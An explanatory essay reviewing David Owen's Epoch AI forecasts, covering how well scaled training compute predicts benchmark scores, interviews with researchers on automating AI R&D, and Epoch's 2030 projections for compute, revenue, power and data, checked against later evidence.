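# David Owen's AI forecasts at Epoch AI: benchmark scores, automated AI research and the year 2030

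## The three studies, and how well training compute predicts benchmark scores

David Owen is a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence (AI). Owen has a background in computer vision and spent time at an industrial laboratory building AI models for surgical video. Three of Owen's works for Epoch make predictions that readers can now check against events.

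The earliest of the three studies is Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, a statistical study. Epoch published a summary on June 9, 2023, with no outside funder listed, and the full paper followed in 2024. Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* appeared on August 27, 2024. It draws on interviews with eight researchers about how far AI systems might take over the work of AI researchers and engineers, and the UK AI Safety Institute funded it. Owen's *What will AI look like in 2030?* appeared on September 16, 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned it, and Epoch AI says the conclusions are the authors' own.

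Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s is a rate of computing. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and it is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, whereas an assistant has a person directing it step by step. Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured past trend, assuming nothing disrupts it. Of the three studies, the 2023 study is the most careful test of trend extrapolation.

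### From model size to a test score

Developers can predict fairly well how much a language model's loss will fall with more training. Loss is the model's average error in guessing the next fragment of text. But people want to know which tasks a model can do, and benchmarks are the usual rough measure of that. Owen studied whether training compute also predicts benchmark scores.

The data cover 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. The two benchmarks are MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks ranging from mathematics to film recommendation. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions built BIG-Bench to be beyond the abilities of the language models of the time.

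The route from model to score runs through the loss, and it starts with a scaling law: a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (text fragments) used in training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a limited number of parameters and training on a limited number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

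Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their theory. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or about 2.00. GPT-3 has the higher predicted loss even though it is two and a half times the size, and four-fifths of its avoidable loss comes from the data term. The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two.

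This is why Owen used scaled compute rather than raw compute, which is roughly 6 × N × D. Scaled compute is the compute that would reach a model's estimated loss if its developers had balanced model size (N) and training data (D) optimally. Since compute depends on the product of N and D, 1% more of either adds the same amount of compute. Where the target loss is reached with the least compute, 1% more of either must also reduce loss by the same amount, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. This equation and the target loss together determine N and D, and scaled compute is then 6ND. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure and sets out the calculation.

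Here is what it does to three well-known models, with compute in units of 10²³ FLOP:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Raw compute (6ND) | Loss | Scaled compute, 2022 constants | Scaled compute, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 | 2.00 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 | 1.99 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 1.94 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

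*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training compute for Gopher and Chinchilla that differs by only about 3%. But on the 2022 constants, Gopher's scaled compute is about a quarter of Chinchilla's. A plot of scores against raw compute would put the two models at nearly the same point on the compute axis and leave the gap in their scores unexplained.

The last column depends on the constants in the Chinchilla scaling formula, which have since been corrected. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication from Epoch itself, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The 2022 fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The original estimates implied an optimum of about 70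 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20. With the corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658), Chinchilla is almost exactly compute-optimal. GPT-3's loss barely changes, to 2.01, but its scaled compute rises by about three-quarters. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the absolute figures are uncertain, including Owen's forecast for BIG-Bench.

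A second weakness appears when the formula is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts held-out models less accurately the further their compute is from that of the models in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Owen's forecast concerns models four orders of magnitude above that.

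### The back-test

After placing every model on the scale, Owen fitted a sigmoid to the scores. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near a ceiling. Its simplest form is score = 1/(1 + e^−(ax + b)), where x is the logarithm of compute, a sets the steepness and b sets the position. Owen used curves with few parameters because most tasks had only tens of data points.

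The back-test matters most, because it is easy to fit a curve to past results. Owen fitted the curve to the weaker models only, extended it, and measured how far it missed the stronger ones. For aggregate scores, Epoch AI reports a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points when extrapolating one order of magnitude ahead, and the error grows gradually with distance. With an error of that size, the curve can distinguish a mediocre model from a strong one but can't rank two strong ones.

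Performance on single tasks is harder to predict. The method predicted over half of the tasks with less than 10% error and clearly beat both chance and a simple per-task average, but it missed by a lot on a minority of tasks, especially those with multiple-choice scoring. One likely reason is that a model learning such a task can stay at the guessing rate for a long while, which leaves no trend for the curve to fit. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in BIG-Bench's harder subset, 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another 5 have at most five.

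The method also fails when only weak models are available, because errors in low scores distort the fitted curve more. If a measured score is two points too high, the curve shifts slightly sideways when the true score is 50%, in the steep middle, but about nine times as far when the true score is 2%, near the bottom. Forecasts of this kind therefore need a benchmark on which scores have already begun to rise, and they are least useful for abilities that no model yet shows.

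Averaging over tasks makes scores much easier to predict, since a sudden jump on one task has little effect on an average that includes two dozen others. But a good forecast of the average may not be a good guide to any particular ability, including the dangerous ones that a policymaker might most want to foresee.

### The BIG-Bench forecast

The 2023 study made a forecast specific enough to check. If trends persisted, Epoch AI expected BIG-Bench scores to pass the estimated human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute. It gave roughly a 90% chance of reaching that level by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast did not include a calendar date.

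The wording refers to BIG-Bench, but the aggregate curves in the summary are for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the subset's makers dropped every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, along with tasks that were too small or awkward to grade. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used the 6,511 questions that remained. Scores on the Hard subset are plain accuracy, while scores on the full benchmark are normalised so that human experts should score near 100. The best models of 2022 averaged under 20 on that normalised scale. A human level of 80% fits the Hard subset much better, and the later published scores are also for that subset, so it is the fairer measure.

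By that measure, models passed 80% earlier than predicted. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023), published that December, gives 83.6% for Gemini Ultra, 83.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 77.7% for Google's older PaLM 2-L. *Compute-intensive models*, a table in Epoch's database, puts GPT-4's raw training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Gemini Ultra's at 5 × 10²⁵. Scaled compute is by definition the least compute needed to reach a given loss under the formula, so it can't exceed raw compute, and GPT-4's must be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less. GPT-4 therefore passed 80% with at most about a third of the predicted compute.

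Gemini Ultra also passed below the threshold, but it is weaker evidence. Epoch AI labels its estimate of the model's training compute low-precision and derived it partly from the model's benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute predicts those scores is partly circular. The argument therefore depends mainly on GPT-4. That model beat the forecast and had come out in March 2023, three months before the forecast was published, though OpenAI had kept its training compute secret.

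This was not a very bad miss, because the outcome was on the early side of a wide forecast. If 6 × 10²⁵ was the middle of Owen's distribution and the uncertainty was symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the 90% figure implies about a one-in-four chance of a crossing at or below 2.1 × 10²⁵.

Prompting may account for part of the gap. Google's scores come from prompts that give the model three worked examples and have it write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared direct answers with written-out reasoning on school mathematics problems, and found that writing out the reasoning nearly doubled the slope of the fitted curve. A curve fitted to models that answer directly would predict gains later than models that write out their reasoning achieve them.

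The outer bound held. In February 2025, Kazemi and colleagues wrote that the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and that developers had dropped it from their reports. That same month xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. The benchmark was therefore saturated before any model came close to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, except perhaps Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶.

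BIG-Bench Hard's replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, swaps each of the 23 tasks for a harder one in the same area. Kazemi and colleagues also removed some shortcuts. In the old shape-recognition task, a drawing command with exactly three straight lines always meant "triangle", so a model could answer correctly without any geometry. They revised each new task until two reference models both scored below 70%. In early 2025 the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% on the new benchmark and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These averages are harmonic means, so a low score on any one task lowers them sharply. Reasoning models use extra compute while they answer, which Owen's horizontal axis doesn't include. The 35-point gap between two kinds of model from the same months is a serious problem for any forecast based on training compute alone.

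### Rival methods

Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with a measure of general ability. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama, and looked for a few weighted averages of those scores that capture most of the differences between models. A single average, called the first principal component or PC-1, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, PC-1 rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differ in how much ability they gain per FLOP. For these "observational scaling laws", Ruan and colleagues then fitted a sigmoid that predicts the score on a harder task from general ability.

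For the back-test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones, with a lower cut-off for arithmetic. The new method predicted scores more accurately on all four BIG-Bench tasks known for abrupt jumps. Converted to percentage points, the typical error (root mean square) fell from 11 to 6 on unscrambling words, from 14 to 6 on questions in Persian, from 25 to 11 on three-digit subtraction and from 35 to 10 on two-digit multiplication. They published their curves in May 2024, and the curves held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

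This comparison is strong evidence against raw compute as a predictor. It is weaker evidence against Owen's method, which uses scaled compute instead of the raw FLOP tested there and so corrects for one of the big differences between model families. The more accurate method in the comparison needs benchmark scores from the model itself, or at least from smaller models in the same family, so it can't predict what a model from a new family will do in two years.

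Pimpale and colleagues tried a more available input, the release date. They did use Owen's scaled compute, so theirs is the fairer contest. They compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard among them. Each method starts from scaled compute or from the date. It then goes either straight to the benchmark score or first to a general measure: PC-1, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers and the votes yield a ranking as in chess. They fitted on earlier models, predicted the next batch, and scored only the predictions for the leading models. The errors, again root mean square and in percentage points:

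| Route to the benchmark score | From scaled compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting scores directly from compute, as Owen does, ranks fourth of the six methods, and predicting them from release date by way of PC-1 ranks first. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date does better because it reflects both compute and improvements in algorithms, while compute leaves out the algorithms. I wouldn't read much into a gap of two or three points, because the test covers few leading models and some of its windows are only two months long.

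Developers of leading models mostly no longer disclose training compute, while release dates and Elo ratings are public. So Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts by predicting Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo. Owen's 2030 report also uses calendar time instead of compute.

Their forecasts also depend on the tools and prompts an agent is given, and no choice of input removes that dependence. For January 2026 they predicted that agents would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in a plain set-up and 87% with the best available tools and prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple set-up and 62% in the best public one, a gap larger than any error in the table.

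Epoch later developed the Epoch Capabilities Index to deal with saturation, which eventually ruins any forecast tied to one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues published the framework behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* on December 2, 2025, with funding and co-authors from Google DeepMind. Each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty and one for how quickly it saturates. Scores follow an S-curve, rising from the guessing rate for models far below a benchmark's difficulty to near 100% for models far above it. Because different benchmarks share some models, the fit can place all of them on a common scale, even models that never took the same test. The original fit covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models; Epoch AI now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

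On this scale the leading models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Unlike Owen, Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and it detected the change within two to three months. This supports using the index to detect acceleration, but it is little evidence of how well a straight line through the index predicts next year's models. The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, such as developers tuning models to the tests.

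Ho and colleagues also estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a similar rate held in 2022 and 2023, a fixed compute threshold would soon have become too high. GPT-4 used a third of the compute that Owen's BIG-Bench forecast called for, a gap equal to about seven months of software progress at that rate.

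## What eight AI researchers expected of automated AI research

Each year, AI researchers reduce the compute needed for a given capability by finding better algorithms, improving data and fixing code. In 2024 Owen asked eight of them how much of this work AI might take over within five years. Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) gives the full account.

### Who the eight were

Owen invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience. He found them through recent papers, existing contacts and referrals. Four of the eight had helped develop large language models at leading companies or in major open-source projects. The other four worked on architectures and algorithms, on improving models after training, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Three were or had recently been at large industrial labs, two worked on open-source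 projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up.

Each hour-long interview was semi-structured, meaning that Owen worked from prepared questions but followed up freely. Participants first described a typical day and predicted which of their tasks AI would automate in the next five years. Owen then showed them two test tasks for AI agents and asked how much time they would save with an agent that could do such tasks. For the thematic analysis, Owen labelled recurring themes in the answers, reviewed the material to refine them, and counted how many participants raised each one.

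Those counts are a poor guide to the whole field. Owen did not choose the eight at random, and even if he had, a view held by six of them could be held by 35% to 97% of all researchers (a 95% confidence interval). The questions were also open-ended, so when two participants named an obstacle, the other six had not rejected it and may not have thought of it. The interviews are much better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

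### The easy and hard parts of the job

Participants described their work as a loop. A researcher forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the result and starts again. Smaller loops sit inside the big one: a bug in a prototype sends the researcher off to form hypotheses about the bug. Owen split the loop into eight tasks and summarised how readily AI might take over each:

| Stage | Task | Prospects for automation |
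|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning, such as choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning, such as experiment plans and priorities | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Making existing code faster or larger in scale | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Easier |
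| Running experiments | Organising training across many machines | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Easier |
| Analysing results | Working out what the results mean | Harder |

Six participants stressed that planning is vital to a project, although it seems to take little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, so the tasks that looked easiest for AI also took up much of researchers' time. If AI did a share s of a researcher's working hours and the rest of the work took as long as before, the researcher would finish projects 1/(1 − s) times as fast. For example, automating half the hours would double the speed. Automating planning would save few hours, so its value would have to come from better choices of what to work on.

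The group split three ways on the five-year outlook. Two were extremely optimistic and expected agents to write and run experiments from a description in ordinary language. Based on how these two said they spent their time, such agents could do half or more of their current work. Four were somewhat optimistic and expected better assistants but little full automation. Two were pessimistic and thought assistants would help mainly with routine programming. One of the pessimists thought an assistant could add at most "a 20 to 50% improvement, and that's pretty optimistic", but also thought a sudden acceleration might depend on AI that replaced human labour rather than assisting it.

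Most participants said they had low confidence in their predictions. The five years run to August 2029 if counted from publication, so less than half of the period has passed as of December 2026.

Owen also recorded what participants thought stood in the way, and whether those who named an obstacle expected it to shrink substantially within the five years:

| Obstacle | Raised by | Of these, expected substantial improvement |
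|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning (using a large body of code or text at once) | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning (following a decision through many connected parts) | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty (tasks far from anything in the training data) | 2 | 0 |

Reliability matters because someone has to check unreliable work. If an agent tries a method and reports failure, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Three participants also expected a shortage of compute, since a lab might prefer to use its chips for experiments rather than agents. Two worried that researchers who no longer write their own code would lose the understanding that leads to new hypotheses.

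Owen's main finding is that participants disagreed far more about when the hard problems would be solved than about which problems were hard. All eight expected automation over the five years to focus more on implementation than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. An agreed order of automation is useful to forecasters because they can test it against new evidence well before 2029.

### The two test tasks

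Owen took both test tasks from agent evaluations that were still being developed. The tasks were too hard for the AI systems of 2024, but easier than an unsolved research problem.

For the first, an agent receives a language model's code and trained weights. It must replace the model's attention mechanism with a sparse version, train the model a little further and measure its performance. Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the others, and sparse attention saves compute by skipping most of the comparisons. Five of the eight researchers thought an agent that could run well-defined experiments like this would speed up AI research considerably. One, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, estimated that such an agent would automate 60% of their own time, which is a speed-up of 2.5 times by the formula above.

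The second task is to fix an error in code that uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. A CUDA stream is a queue of operations that the chip carries out in order. Different streams can run at once, so one may read a number before another has finished writing it. Six of the eight thought an agent able to debug such errors would speed up research meaningfully. One of them estimated that debugging takes around 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure. Another said an agent that fixed only simple errors would still help.

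The doubters thought the tests were too easy. One said the sparse attention job would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and pointed out that the worst bugs produce wrong numbers without an error message.

The two participants who were pessimistic about the next five years also doubted that passing these tests would mean much. Owen infers that they may have expected the same progress in AI as the other participants but thought it would be less useful for research. If so, benchmark scores could not settle the disagreement. Five participants said they would rather measure how much more productive researchers become with AI tools.

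### Later interviews

Two other groups have since published similar interviews. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, held in March 2024, before Owen's report came out. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a human, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. The five guessed that AI progress would go 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run.

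Those guesses imply steeply diminishing returns. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the amount of labour, doubling the pace takes nearly five times the labour at the optimistic end of the range and 900 times at the pessimistic end. A large gain in researchers' productivity could therefore produce a much smaller gain in progress.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Seventeen described the same sequence, in which AI first gets good at coding, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Fifteen separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven named compute as a possible limit. Owen's group, a third the size, had described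 much the same order of automation a year earlier.

At least some researchers had come to expect larger speedups. One scientist at a leading lab looked forward to tools that would make coding five times as fast, well above the 50% speedup that Owen's pessimist had called optimistic. Researchers again disagreed mostly about timing and obstacles, and their views differed by employer. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw a need for conceptual breakthroughs. The company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies.

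### More code and faster research

Participants in both interview studies expected coding to be automated first, and it has been. Yet the first careful trials of coding assistants gave conflicting results. Forethought cites a field experiment with GitHub Copilot by Cui and colleagues as evidence that code completion speeds up developers. But in a trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced open-source developers took longer to complete their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, by 19% according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. One of Owen's participants had complained in 2024 that AI-written code contained errors that took time to debug, which would be expected to slow developers down.

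The slowdown finding applies to the tools available at the time. By February 2026, METR (2026) was reporting new data on how AI speeds up developers. The labs' own figures had also risen steeply. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives 50% for 2026. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, according to company figures that Kwa (2026) analyses.

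Writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa, who works at METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate. When code is easier to produce, people also do things that weren't worth doing before. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) separates speed from value because finishing extra low-priority tasks quickly can increase people's speed more than the value of their work.

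Asking staff directly hasn't worked well either. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that the company's survey of its own staff was weak evidence, citing the small sample, the way the questions were framed, and people's poor judgment of their own speed-up. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a self-reported fourfold productivity gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview.

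The best evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises. Over 11 weeks, a METR team examined internal data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against the view of many of Owen's interviewees that compute would limit progress early.

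The estimate is uncertain, though, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling plausibly caused by AI as a warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, concludes from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating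 AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

To better track the automation of AI research, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures that companies, governments or outside groups could collect. They include randomised comparisons of people and AI on research tasks, research headcount, the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, and records of how researchers spend their time. Owen had suggested recording researchers' screens to see where their hours go. Chan and colleagues also propose measures of oversight, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many AI-introduced errors get past human reviewers. They recommend reading the measures together, since none tracks automation perfectly.

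### Can AI choose the experiments?

Most of this evidence concerns the work that everyone expected AI to take over first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of the work they expected AI to take over later. It measures how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them when it doesn't have to do the coding.

The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. There are eight tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks through the same Coder, with at least two experts per task.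 They used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

Owen's two most optimistic participants predicted agents that would implement experiments from a researcher's description. Two years later, 24 experts worked this way with the Coder, at least on experiments small enough for one chip.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline. The best human attempt needed on average 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average Claude run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled about every 15 months throughout.

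TasteVal covers two parts of Owen's workflow. One is detailed planning, whose difficulty participants had left unclear, and the other is some of the analysis of results, which they thought hard. Opus 5.5's result shows that planning experiments wasn't the lasting barrier that some expected, but TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research problem, which looked hardest of all.

The models were still weak at analyzing results. The strongest human experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to real research, where there is no clean measure of progress. The two models they tested this way became roughly half as efficient, but with only four tasks the drop was not statistically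 significant.

The pessimists have a point about novelty, but so far it applies to people too. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, in which case the test can't distinguish inventive researchers from competent ones.

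Two of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected AI to produce ideas easily but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, TasteVal, tests something close to this by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Anthropic has built a benchmark for judging proposals, called TASTE, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and experienced researchers' verdicts on which of each pair is better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with those verdicts 77% of the time, so the verdicts are an imperfect standard. A model could do badly on TASTE because the experts were wrong, whereas TasteVal compares models' predictions with how the experiments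 turned out.

Fully automating AI R&D is harder than passing any of these tests. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged in September that the model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to automate AI R&D completely.

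## The 2030 projections for compute, money and power

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full report behind Owen's 2030 forecasts, begins with the chips, money, text and electricity that AI development consumes. For each, Epoch measured recent growth, extended it to 2030 and looked for anything likely to stop it. A similar extrapolation of the 2020 trend in training compute would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately.

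The projections lean on one another. More compute makes models more capable, capable models earn more, and the revenue persuades investors to pay for more compute. Epoch therefore calls investment the largest uncertainty. By late 2026 the projections stood like this:

| Trend | Projection to 2030 | Latest value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4–5x a year, to 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from 2025 | Unmeasured since 2025 |
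| Largest training cluster | $100–200 billion | One site at about $35 billion | On course |
| AI company revenue | About 3x a year | 3.5x in the first eight months of 2026 | Ahead |
| Installed chip capacity | 2.3x a year | 3.3x a year since 2022, now slowing | Ahead |
| Power for frontier training | 2.1x a year, to about 10 GW | Largest site at about 1 GW | On course |
| AI's share of world electricity | 1.2% or 2.4% | Tens of gigawatts | Ahead |
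| Public human-written text | Possibly exhausted before 2027 | No public figures | Unmeasured |
| Price of a given capability | Falls 10x a year or more | Falls about 13x a year | On course |

### Training compute

Training compute for leading models had grown 4–5x a year since 2010. Five more years of fourfold growth would multiply it by 4⁵ = 1,024, which matches the projected thousandfold rise to 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest cluster of 2020 had a peak speed of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so it would need 10¹¹ seconds, or almost 3,200 years, to complete a training run of that size.

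Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so reaching 10²⁹ would take only a 200-fold increase from there. The thousandfold figure assumes that the largest models of 2025 took about 10²⁶ FLOP.

In September 2026 Grok 4 was still the largest known training run. Fourfold annual growth would have put the largest run near 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Developers' secrecy probably explains much of the gap, but the largest actual run may also be below the trend. *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch's data, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 10^26.6 FLOP and the later GPT-5 at 10^25.8, about a sixth as much. Even if no run has exceeded Grok 4's compute, growth of 3.8x a year would still bring the largest run to 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

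Estimates of a model's undisclosed compute are rough because outsiders multiply guesses about the number of chips, how efficiently they ran and for how long. If two of those guesses are each off by a factor of two, the result can be four times too high or too low. The growth rate is better known than any single model's compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts it at 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. At that pace, a fourfold error in one model's compute equals about a year of growth.

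### Is scaling "hitting a wall"?

Epoch AI found little public evidence that the scaling laws have broken down, which would mean that extra compute no longer lowers the loss as predicted. Some people mean this when they say scaling is hitting a wall, but others mean something different.

Others mean that the loss still falls but useful abilities improve less than expected. Epoch's counterexample is GPT-4.5, which scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and 26% higher on hard mathematics problems. Models had generally gained 14% and 19% on those tests for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 was therefore on trend if it used about 25 times the compute of GPT-4o, and above trend if it used less. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for either model, so this is weak evidence.

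Epoch does accept that scaling is getting harder to fund, power and supply with data.

Results since then suggest that AI progress has not stalled. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In an April 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Denain and Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models.

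But this also complicates the 2030 report's premise that compute drives progress, because progress sped up while the largest known training run stayed the same size. Epoch had allowed for this by counting reasoning training as part of training compute, and by arguing that the best new algorithms are those that let developers use more compute. Outsiders can't test that defence because they don't know how much compute the leading companies use for reasoning training.

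Reasoning models also raised the worry that developers would shift their chips from training to inference (running finished models). Epoch replies that neglecting either one is wasteful. For example, a company might use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training let the model do the same work with a tenth of the inference, the company could use 10 units for each and cut its total from 101 to 20. In the figures Epoch collected, inference took 60–80% of compute, so the two were of similar size. However, newer hardware favours inference. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x.

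### Text

Epoch estimates the stock of public human-written text at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens, and training datasets had grown 2.7x a year. According to the full report, developers could exhaust the stock before 2027, while according to Epoch AI's summary it will last until at least 2027. At that growth rate, the tenfold uncertainty in the stock shifts the date it runs out by 2.3 years, so the two projections hardly conflict.

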